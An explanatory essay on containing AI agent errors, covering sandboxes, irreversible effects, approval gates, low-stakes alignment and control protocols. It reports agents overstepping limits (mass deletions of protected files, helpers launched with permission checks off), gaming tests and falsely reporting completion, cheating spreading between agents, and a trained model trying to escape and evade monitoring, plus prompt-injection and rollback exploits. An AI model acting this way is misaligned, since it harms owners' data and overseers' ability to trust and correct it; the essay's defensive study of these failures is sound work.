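A limit on an action's reach must apply to the data's actual location. In September 2026, an agent deleted 48,000 files after following Windows junctions from a test copy to the originals, which it had been told to leave alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the copy contained 614 of these links, and the agent had already finished 10 of its 11 repair jobs without trouble. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletions to a clean-up script the agent had written.

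The script deleted about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. These figures come from a Reddit post by the developer, which TechRadar notes is no longer online.

A filter would probably not have helped, because deleting old test files was part of the job. A rule that checked only whether each path began inside the test folder would have failed too, because the paths through the junctions began there. A cap of 8,000 deletions would have stopped the script early, but it might already have deleted up to 8,000 live files. If the agent had run under an account that could read the original files but not change them, the system would have refused all 48,218 deletions.

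### What tight limits cost

Limits also block legitimate work. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox did not suit the task. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests, building projects or using the graphics processor. The harness then typically offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and users who saw this offer often enough tended to switch the sandbox off. One Cursor user turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

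Saltzer and Schroeder had anticipated this problem in 1975. They argued that protection must be easy to use, so that people apply it routinely and correctly. A looser limit that users leave on can be safer than a strict one that they switch off. Suppose an error would cost $100,000 without any limit. A strict limit reduces this to $1,000, but users have it switched off 20% of the time. The expected cost of an error is then

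0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,800.

A looser limit of $10,000 that users switch off only 2% of the time lowers the expected cost to $11,800. This assumes that errors are equally likely whether the limit is on or off. The Cursor case suggests that assumption is too optimistic, because people switch off protection just when they are about to do something risky, such as a bulk deletion.

Temporary exceptions may reduce the temptation to remove a limit for a whole session. YoloFS lets the user decide about an unexpected file when the agent first tries to open it, so nobody has to predict every need in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends granting extra privileges for a single sub-task and withdrawing them as soon as it ends. It also suggests starting agents with little access and widening it in phases. Jarmak would widen access separately for each class of action, so that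 a good record of editing code would not qualify an agent to delete databases.

Limits can also give less reason to approve every step to users, who then know the worst possible result. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its task, and points out that Codex can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage.

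For a spending cap, it is possible to estimate how tight the limit should be. Suppose that on a share *q* of days an agent goes wrong and uses up the whole cap, and that each dollar of legitimate refunds held back by the cap costs the company *b* dollars in complaints and extra work. Raising the cap by one dollar adds *q* dollars to the expected daily loss. It saves *b* dollars on each day when legitimate refunds exceed the cap. The two balance when

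*P*(legitimate refunds exceed the cap) = *q*/*b*.

If an agent goes wrong on one day in 1,000 and each delayed dollar costs five cents, the right-hand side is 2%. Legitimate refunds should then reach the cap on about one day in 50, so a cap they never reach is probably too high. When they do reach it, an employee can approve a higher limit that expires at midnight.

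## Effects that cannot be taken back

Backups restore only data that the owner controls, but payments, messages and machines also change things outside the owner's control. If an agent makes a payment and the owner then restores last night's copy of the accounts, the record of the payment disappears but the recipient still has the money. A spending cap limits how much an agent can pay out, but it doesn't recover money already sent.

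*The Transaction Concept* (1981), by the database researcher Jim Gray, divides the actions in a database transaction into protected, unprotected and real ones. If the system cancels the transaction, it can and must undo protected actions, such as changing a record. It does not have to undo unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file. Nobody can undo a real action, and Gray's examples are operating a cash dispenser and moving an aeroplane's wings. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview in Dr. Dobb's, he adds drilling a hole in metal and handing somebody a dollar bill.

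Gray uses a Greek myth to explain the difference between effects that can be undone and effects that can't. Theseus unwound a ball of string as he searched the Labyrinth for the Minotaur. After killing it, he followed the string back to the entrance. The string was a log that let him undo his journey, but following it did not bring the Minotaur back to life.

One rule is that a system must postpone actions that cannot be undone until it commits the transaction. Until then it only lists them in a log, so cancelling the transaction leaves nothing to undo. Each listed action has a number, so if the system crashes while carrying out the list and starts again, it can discard duplicates.

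Researchers who study crash recovery call a related difficulty the output commit problem. Many programs save their state at intervals, and after a crash they return to one of these saved states, called checkpoints, and continue from there. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. Before a system sends any output, it must therefore make sure it can recover the state it is sending from. Otherwise it might restart from a point before the payout, with no record that the customer already has the cash.

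These two rules keep a system's records consistent with what it has done in the world, but they do not ensure that the action was right. An agent that pays the wrong supplier but records the payment accurately satisfies both.

### The undoable mail server

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a mail server that came close to a complete undo. Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly and the server loses legitimate mail for two days. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter but also everything that arrived since the backup. Their system instead works in three steps:

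1. Rewind: it returns the whole server, including the operating system, to a moment before the mistake.
2. Repair: the administrator corrects the filter or makes any other change.
3. Replay: it repeats the incoming deliveries and the users' actions on the repaired server.

Replay works because the system records what each user wanted to do, not which bytes changed on the disk. If a user deletes a message, for example, the log records that the user asked to delete that message. The repaired server can then carry out the same request, even if it stores mail differently.

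People read their mail before the repair, so the corrected filter may remove a message that somebody has already seen. Brown and Patterson compare this to the paradoxes in time travel stories. Changes to mail that nobody has seen are harmless and often the purpose of the repair, so the system looks for changes to what users have already seen and can run a compensating action for them. For example, a mail server might leave a note explaining why a message has gone. The note may reassure the reader, but if the message was a fraudulent invoice they have already paid, removing it doesn't return the money.

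Sharing information often becomes irreversible when someone sees it, not when the system stores it. If an agent saves a mistaken draft to a shared folder, the mistake can be undone until a colleague opens the draft.

### Secrets, messages, payments, physical acts and publication

Compensation exists for most outside effects, but it always leaves something behind.

| Effect | Possible compensation | What remains |
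|---|---|---|
| Secret read | Replace the password or key | Whatever someone did with it before the change |
| Message sent | Send a correction or an apology | What the recipient knows and has done because of it |
| Payment settled | Ask for a refund, or go to court | Fees and delay, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |
| Physical act | Repair, replace or pay damages | Injuries, used materials and lost time |
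| Publication | Take it down and publish a correction | Other people's copies, and readers whom nobody can identify |

Replacing a leaked password only prevents future misuse, so the owner has to replace it before a thief uses it. Some secrets, such as a patient's medical history, cannot be replaced. An agent cannot unread a secret, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent reads it. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a program with a malicious component that tries to read the user's private login key. The build command looks harmless, but the request from YoloFS includes the name of the key file, so the user can refuse.

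Actions that send messages can be hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate disclosure as irreversible, but when an action only triggers a notification as a side effect, they classify it by how easily someone can reverse the main change. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even if it automatically emails 40 people. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who includes every notification may choose a higher class. Operators can avoid this ambiguity by holding back automatic notifications until someone has reviewed the agent's changes.

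Whether a payment can be corrected depends largely on who has to act. Gray points out that an employer who has underpaid someone can make a second payment. But recovering an overpayment requires the recipient's cooperation. In the interview, he says he could only ask for the dollar bill back, which is a new action with its own outcome. Bank holds help only before the money has gone.

Physical acts add the problem of timing. Gray mentions the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which move at a particular moment. If an agent closes a cooling valve and reopens it ten minutes later, the machine has still gone ten minutes without cooling.

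Publishing differs from sending an ordinary message because the publisher usually doesn't know who has read it. A company that emails a price list to the wrong customer can write to that customer. If an agent puts the list on a public website, the company can remove the page but cannot send a correction to everyone who saw it or find every copy.

### Payments repeated after a rollback

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also create new outside effects. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. When the agent contacts Bob's service to confirm receipt, a faulty reply crashes it. The harness then restores the agent to a checkpoint before the transfer. The agent has no memory of paying, so it sends Bob another $500 with a new reference number.

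Banks and other services try to prevent duplicate transactions by rejecting a second request with the same reference number. This works with ordinary programs, which can save the number and send it again. Older recovery methods also rely on programs being repeatable. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, a system that logs every chance event can replay a program exactly as it ran before. But a language model may write a different request each time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of small rounding differences in the processors. If the reference number also changes, the bank has no reason to connect the two transfers.

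Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent from a checkpoint could make it repeat a payment. They used Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. A second payment went through in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. A dishonest payee could exploit this repeatedly, receiving (*k* + 1) × $500 after *k* crashes. The test was small and artificial, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how often real agents pay twice.

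A rollback can also revive a permission that someone has already used. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a malicious employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. When the simulated server checked only that the token was genuine, both attempts succeeded. When it kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Restoring the agent doesn't affect that list because it is stored on the server.

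The researchers found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including emails sent twice and customers charged again. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Google warns developers in its framework's documentation that rewinding an agent does not undo the agent's effects on outside systems.

ACRFence, a proposed remedy, is a program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a rollback, it compares each new call with the record. If the new call means the same as an old one, the program returns the old reply without running the call again. If the call differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. If the call would reuse a spent credential, the program warns the agent beforehand.

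A language model would make these comparisons, and it could misjudge them or be deceived. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built the system. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work with a computer-checked specification of how an agent should continue from a checkpoint. It tests five frameworks against the specification and provides a fix.

For many payments, a simpler precaution is for the harness to derive the reference from the invoice number, so that the model never chooses it. A second attempt to pay the same invoice then has the same reference, and the bank can reject it. Gray's numbered log relied on the same idea. The precaution does not help with payments that have no natural identifier, such as a gift to a friend.

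### Refusing actions below a threshold

Since no copy can reverse these effects, the remaining option is to stop a harmful action before it happens. POLAR, the program that Kang and colleagues tested on customer service tasks, does this with a score for how well someone could reverse an action. Let *w* be the confidence, between 0 and 1, that people have assigned to an undo rule, and let *ℓ* be the share of value lost in compensation. Each step of an undo plan then scores

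- *w* if it exactly reverses the action, provided that any conditions on the reversal hold
- *w*(1 − *ℓ*) if it only compensates for the action
- 0 if the action irreversibly uses something up or has an effect outside the system.

The plan's score is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. A compensation with *w* = 0.95 and *ℓ* = 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes.

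The threshold is less precise than it looks, because the 979 plans that passed had only four different scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81). Raising the threshold to 0.85 would have excluded 10.7% of them, and raising it to 0.90 would have excluded another 21.6%. In practice, whoever sets the threshold is deciding which compensations are good enough. In a separate set of decisions on the airline tasks, an acceptable plan existed 36.6% of the time at a threshold of 0.80 but only 17.6% at 0.85.

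The zero for outside effects causes more problems. In the shop tasks, POLAR blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they had effects outside the system. It blocked returns 150 times with one model. Many of these refusals may have been wrong, since customers often have good reason to return things, but Kang and colleagues had no independent labels showing which blocked actions were harmful.

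Another version tested on the airline tasks had no usable undo rules, so it blocked nearly every change. It raised the average score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment provides no evidence that searching for an undo plan works better than refusing almost everything. An agent that handles refunds or sends letters also has to take some irreversible actions as part of its job, so someone must be able to approve them.

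### Testing an approval gate

An approval gate pauses selected actions until a person approves or rejects them. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how well different gates would work by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the data the agent would read. The other 1,209 were harmless, and 1,112 of these came from simulated customer service.

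The attack succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of them, the researchers could link the success to a particular action by the agent, and they checked whether each of three gates would have paused that action. The first gate pauses only severe actions, the second is a read/write rule that pauses changes but not reading, and the third is the researchers' own session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the session guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list, which was empty in this test.

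| Gate | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Web visits classed as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The session guard paused 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more requests in harmless runs. The whole gain depends on how the gate classes a visit to a web page (last row). A read/write rule allows the visit because opening a page looks like reading, but a web address can carry data. If a planted instruction makes an agent open a page whose address includes a customer's phone number, the website's owner receives the number. The session guard pauses such visits after the agent has read data. When Waghmare and Sufi classed web visits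 as ordinary reading, the number of paused attack actions fell back to 18.

A read/write rule that also paused web visits would presumably have caught the same 11 actions. The result supports treating web access as a possible disclosure, but it does not show that the five reversibility classes make a better gate. Pauses may also be more frequent in other work. A customer service agent has little reason to browse the web, whereas a research agent may open hundreds of pages after reading its first file.

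The score of 29 out of 29 leaves out 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not link to one action, so the true share for all 47 could be anywhere between 62% and 100%. In the replay, the researchers counted pauses for approval without asking anyone to approve an action or assuming what a reviewer would have decided. A real refusal could have changed the rest of the run.

Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy before certain private file changes so that those changes would no longer need approval. This removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in harmless runs. The simulation covered only additions to files, but it suggests that better backups may do little to reduce approval requests when most of an agent's work affects other people.

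### Approval fatigue

The session guard would have interrupted 651 of the 770 successful harmless runs at least once. Across all the harmless runs, it would have requested approval for more than a fifth of the agent's calls. People who face that many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

In Zhong and colleagues' study of file misuse, weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the approval request didn't include enough information for the user to decide. Some reports involved both problems. These figures can't show how risky automatic approval is, but they show that an approval step can exist without affecting what happens.

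Zhong and colleagues give an example of an uninformative approval request. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex displayed a shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and offered an option to stop asking about the editing command. A user who chose that option to save time might also be approving later edits to more important files. Caper addresses this problem for changes that a program can try out first by reporting their observed effects.

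Suppose a gate pauses a share *c* of harmful actions and reviewers mistakenly approve a share *m* of those. The share it prevents is

*c*(1 − *m*).

A gate that pauses every harmful action but tires its reviewers until *m* is 40% prevents 60% of those actions. A narrower gate that pauses 80% and keeps *m* at 10% prevents 72%. But a gate can also be too narrow. The gate for severe actions made 43% fewer requests than the session guard but paused only 9 of the 29 attack actions. Even if its reviewers rejected all 9, the session guard would prevent more attack actions unless its own reviewers approved more than 69% of the harmful requests. With automatic approval, *m* is 100% and neither gate prevents anything.

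Somebody has to choose carefully which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies leave this choice to the system's designers or operators, not the agent. The PocketOS agent, for example, would probably have judged approval unnecessary.

The agencies' examples of actions that need approval are the deletion of critical records, system resets and outgoing network traffic. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. This is especially important for effects outside the system, because without a log nobody knows which people to contact or which passwords to change. They suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. Agents running on the same model may share a mistaken belief, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

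Approving every outgoing request individually would soon exhaust any reviewer. A list of trusted destinations reduces the number of requests that need approval, but it has to be narrow. If the list includes a site where anyone can publish, such as a public code repository, an agent can still disclose a secret there without approval.

Operators can also reduce the number of decisions by postponing real actions, as Gray recommended. An agent that writes to 30 customers can put the letters in an outbox for a person to review the text and recipients together before any are sent. The reviewer learns more from this than from 30 requests to run a mail command. Postponement doesn't work when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, for example to learn whether a supplier has accepted an order. Such an action needs its own approval at the time, from someone who can see what it will do and has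 few enough requests to read each one.

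## From one recoverable action to many

Suppose a company requires approval for its agents' irreversible actions and has made all the others recoverable. How thousands of recoverable actions combine determines whether the company can let the agents work and fix their errors itself as they appear.

### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which the policy would be sound. He calls a situation low-stakes when a handful of decisions cannot make much difference. All that matters is the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

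Suppose the AI makes *T* decisions. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of the future if the AI chooses *y* at step *t* and then behaves as intended at every later step. Let *ρ* be the largest difference that one choice can make to this value, and let *k* be the latency, the number of steps before a system retrained on a decision comes into use. The goal is for the AI's total value to fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than a constant times

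*ρk*√*T*.

If *ρ* is $10, *k* is 100 and the AI makes a million decisions, this comes to $1 million, or $1 per decision (ignoring the constant). As the AI makes more decisions, the total loss grows but the average shrinks, so 100 million decisions come to $10 million, or ten cents per decision. The product *ρk*, here $1,000, is the damage the AI can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only if that is small compared with everything at stake.

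The definition of *U* assumes good behaviour afterwards, so damage that later actions can easily repair adds little to *ρ*. Soft deletion, staging and spending caps therefore lower *ρ*, while faster detection and retraining lower *k*.

Low stakes would remove one of the hardest problems in alignment, which is that a model can behave well in training and badly in a situation nobody foresaw. If an agent misreads a new type of invoice, developers can train it on those invoices and accept the losses in the meantime. They still need a good measure of what they want the agent to do. Christiano also requires that AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simple class of learning problems, and he gives only informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks.

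The approach fails when one decision can be ruinous. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that if losses have no upper limit, a single careless trial can make the expected loss infinite. Standard learning methods run this risk because they begin by trying every option once. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets a stricter goal, that the total expected shortfall must shrink to zero, and relies on a mentor who almost always acts safely.

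*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, builds on the low-stakes idea by imagining an AI company that uses an agent for research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent using debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner. If this works, at most a share *ε* of the agent's actions are bad, and continued training keeps the share within that limit. The company then has to show that serious sabotage needs at least *Z* bad actions and that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

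With 10,000 actions in a run and an *ε* of 0.1%, for example, the agent would take about ten bad actions, far too few if sabotage needed 50. The resets stop bad actions from adding up across runs, although Buhl and colleagues concede that an agent might interfere with the resets, or mislead people gradually through papers that contain no false statement. *Unexploitable search* describes a related problem in tasks with several acceptable answers, where an AI system could exploit its freedom to choose among them over time without ever giving an unacceptable one. Buhl and colleagues judge that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and it does not apply where a few actions can do great harm.

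### The argument for correcting errors as they come

For a company with many agents, the argument has four premises:

- Each action is recoverable.
- Somebody notices harm in time.
- Recovery costs less than the harm it repairs.
- The people who carry out recoveries keep the power to do so.

If all of these assumptions hold, the company can correct errors as they occur. The assumptions are easier to believe about one deleted file than about a year of work by hundreds of agents.

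### Decisions that rest on earlier ones

A series of actions can be hard to undo even if each one is easy to undo. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a supplier's delivery time in a company's records from 14 days to 4. A purchasing agent then orders less stock, a sales agent promises customers quick delivery, and a manager gives up the lease on a warehouse. Anyone can change the 4 back to 14 in a few seconds, but this does not restock the shelves or bring back the warehouse. In compensation theory, correcting the number does not commute with the decisions based on it.

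The number of affected decisions can grow quickly. If each wrong decision leads to *r* more on average, then after *m* rounds the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᵐ.

The total stays below two when *r* is one half, but reaches 2,047 after ten rounds when *r* is two. A mistake in a report that few people use may therefore stay small for months, while a mistake in a database that feeds other systems needs attention within a few rounds.

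Within one agent's session, a program can deal with this fairly well. Zhai and colleagues built one for users who change their instructions mid-task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and cannot be exactly undone. It keeps everything before that action, reverses or compensates for the rest where possible, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, the results were about as good as starting again, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the program had a full, ordered record of one agent's actions, which usually doesn't exist when several agents and a manager have all used the same wrong number.

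Agents that keep long-term memories have the same difficulty with their own notes. In *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), an agent learns that a project's deadline has moved, but its memory system does not re-examine the meetings and team assignments that depended on the old date. *MEME* (2026) tests for this fault. *Always-On Agents* reports that current systems scored 3% on tasks where a change should have carried through to other facts, and 1% on tasks where the agent should have recognised that it no longer knew the answer. Most had stored both the change and the rule connecting the facts, but did not retrieve the change when they needed it. *MemDerive* (2026), a later benchmark, also found that memory systems rarely carry implicit changes through.

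Researchers have paid much less attention to repairing stored information than to using it. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* classifies, 269 deal with retrieving information and only 27 offer any form of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. None reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. The share with rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, so interest is growing. These figures cover only research works, and commercial products may do better or worse.

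One possible remedy is to record each item's source. The survey describes a method that withdraws everything derived from a bad source and republishes only the items that pass a new check. This would work for the delivery time if the purchasing and sales agents had logged the number they used. It works less well with summaries, which often drop their sources, and it can list but not withdraw commitments that people have made outside the system.

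### Harm that nobody notices

Small changes can also go unnoticed. Suppose a faulty rule makes an agent lower a shop's prices by 0.1% a day, and an automatic check flags any daily change above 1%. After a year, prices are 31% lower and the check has never raised an alert. The shop could have reversed the change on any of those days. A check against the price 90 days earlier would have shown a fall of nearly 9%, so monitoring should compare current values with much older ones as well as limit each step.

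Some harm is hard to recognise even when people look straight at it. Christiano imagines safeguards that spread every big change over thousands of days, and argues that AI could still cause huge trouble because "the situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops this worry for AI agents that do safety research. Most sciences correct their errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, their company may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Training the agents on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers catch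 and leaves the ones they miss.

Agents' own reports of their actions are unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Training agents as a group may further reduce what they report. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents rewarded for collective results continued to refuse harmful actions but reported less to humans in two of three oversight scenarios.

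This objection is much weaker for plain destruction. A missing database stops people from working, and most users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed the harm at once. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that somebody will notice deleted files and failed bookings in time, but that assumption is doubtful for advice, analysis and research.

### The cost of many small repairs

Even when people notice an error, repairing it may not be worth the trouble. Suppose an agent makes billing errors that cost the company $2 each, and correcting one takes $20 worth of an employee's time. A sensible manager will leave each error alone. After 10,000 of them, the company has lost $20,000, although every one was recoverable.

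Repairing them together can change the result. If a program to correct the bills costs $5,000 to write and 50 cents per bill to run, it pays for itself once there are more than 3,333 mistakes. Correcting all 10,000 would cost $10,000 and save $20,000. But the program needs a reliable log of what the agent changed. And while the manager waits for enough mistakes to justify writing the program, other decisions may come to depend on the wrong bills.

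People can also lose the ability to recover without any agent trying to take it from them. Buhl and colleagues mention the risk that people who rely too much on AI assistants will lose skills. Crane could help the rental firms rebuild their bookings because payment records and emails existed elsewhere and people knew how to read them. A firm whose agents handle all of its bookings may have nobody left who knows how. Anthropic expects that some institutions will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people, and warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A company can guard against losing these skills by rehearsing recoveries without its agents, which also tests whether staff credentials still work.

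### Errors that spread between agents

A recovery team that can cope with a few mistakes at a time may fail if many arrive together. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain error today, and the team can repair up to ten. The average number of errors is one, whether or not the errors are independent. But the chance of more than ten is below one in 100 million if they are independent, and one in 100 if either all the agents make the error or none do.

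*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that real agents can be far from independent. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

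When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but other models also followed the example.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
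| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The instructions mattered too. When lone agents read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and whose instructions lacked that sentence.

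The most important result for recovery is that many agents still copied a cheat after its approval was withdrawn. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. So if a company reverses a bad change but leaves it visible in a shared log, other agents may still copy it. Nobody has yet tested whether removing the rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

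Fresh starts helped. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Warnings also helped when they came early: after an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it.

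Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These experiments cover only programming tasks with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. In a Google DeepMind experiment, an agent came up with the first cheat without being prompted. Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents started work on 71 open mathematical problems at 11:18 one morning. The system automatically put each accepted proof in a library that all the agents could read. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that redefining the symbols in a theorem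 could make an unproven statement trivially true without the checker detecting it. Agents looking in the library for good methods found the false proofs, and by 12:43 the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Some agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the channel they had for complaints.

Outside experiments of this sort, it is harder to tell whether agents copied one another or responded to a shared cause. By Redwood Research's count, about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the behavior spread between agents. A recovery team faces the same surge of damage in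 either case, but prevention depends on the cause. Separating agents stops them from copying one another, but it does not help if they run on the same model and meet the same impossible task.

### Whether easy undo encourages delegation

Undo can also change how much work people give to agents, and designers already rely on this. YoloFS asks for permission less often because users can reject the changes later, and Zhai and colleagues want agents to keep working while users send corrections, instead of pausing for approval. It is still an open question whether users hand over more work, or riskier work, once undo is easy. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people delegate with and without it.

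Suppose a company gives agents 100 tasks a week. Each task has a 1% chance of damaging data worth $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of disclosing a secret at a cost of $2,000. The expected loss is $10 plus $2 per task, or $1,200 a week. An undo function that recovers 90% of the damaged data reduces this to $1 plus $2 per task, or $300 a week. If the company then delegated 400 tasks a week at the same risk per task, its expected loss would return to $1,200.

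If the company then delegates four times as many tasks, the expected loss returns to $1,200. If data damage were the only risk, the company would have to delegate ten times as many tasks to cancel the benefit. The difference comes from the disclosures, which undo cannot reverse and which now cost $800 a week instead of $200. If people also start to delegate riskier tasks, the benefit disappears sooner.

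The company may still be better off, because it gets 300 more tasks done each week. But its staff will mostly see mistakes they can easily undo, and may come to think of the agents as safe in general. After adding an undo function, a company should therefore track how many payments its agents make and how much confidential data they handle, since the function protects neither.

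## Which safeguards hold against a capable agent that opposes them

Most of the agents described so far destroyed things by mistake. The PocketOS agent guessed wrongly about a storage volume, and nothing suggests that it would have tried to get around a 48-hour delay. An opposed agent, unlike one that only makes mistakes, works against its safeguards. It may do so because a safeguard blocks its goal, such as a high score on a test, even if it has no ill will towards people.

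Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how training can produce an agent that opposes its safeguards. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to escape its isolated test area and evade safety monitoring, and it was willing to tamper with the program that scored it. None of the released models Anthropic tested in the same security simulations misbehaved to the same degree. Agents also oppose safeguards outside simulations, as OpenAI's did in their July 2026 break-in.

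The damage often doesn't show whether an agent caused it deliberately or by mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' commentary on a document from the company, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned about the helpers only from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because the company has no record of what the agent was doing.

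AI companies therefore need to plan for an agent that opposes their safeguards. A control protocol is a set of rules and checks meant to keep an AI system's actions safe even if the system works against its developers. Its designers assume that the agent wants to cause harm and ask what harm it could still cause under the protocol.

Suppose that destroying a database takes two separate commands, and that an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of sending each by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, it will send both one time in a million. An agent that opposes the safeguard will send both on purpose, so the second command adds almost no protection unless someone else has to send it.

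### The reference monitor test

Computer security researchers met this problem when people began to share computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) advised the US Air Force on machines that held both secret and unclassified data and served people with different clearances. Operating systems already protected users from one another's faulty programs, but Anderson found that they gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attack.

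The usual solution was to admit only people cleared for the most secret data on the machine. This removed the problem by assuming that every user was trustworthy. A company that gives an agent wide access because its model behaves well in tests makes the same assumption.

Anderson's alternative was a reference monitor, a checker that stands between programs and everything they use. Whenever a program asks to read a file or change a record, the monitor compares the request with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

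- It must check every request, including those from the operating system itself.
- The programs and people it governs must be unable to alter it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test whether it is correct.

Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate that much code. He wanted to put the security functions into a small kernel that people could check separately.

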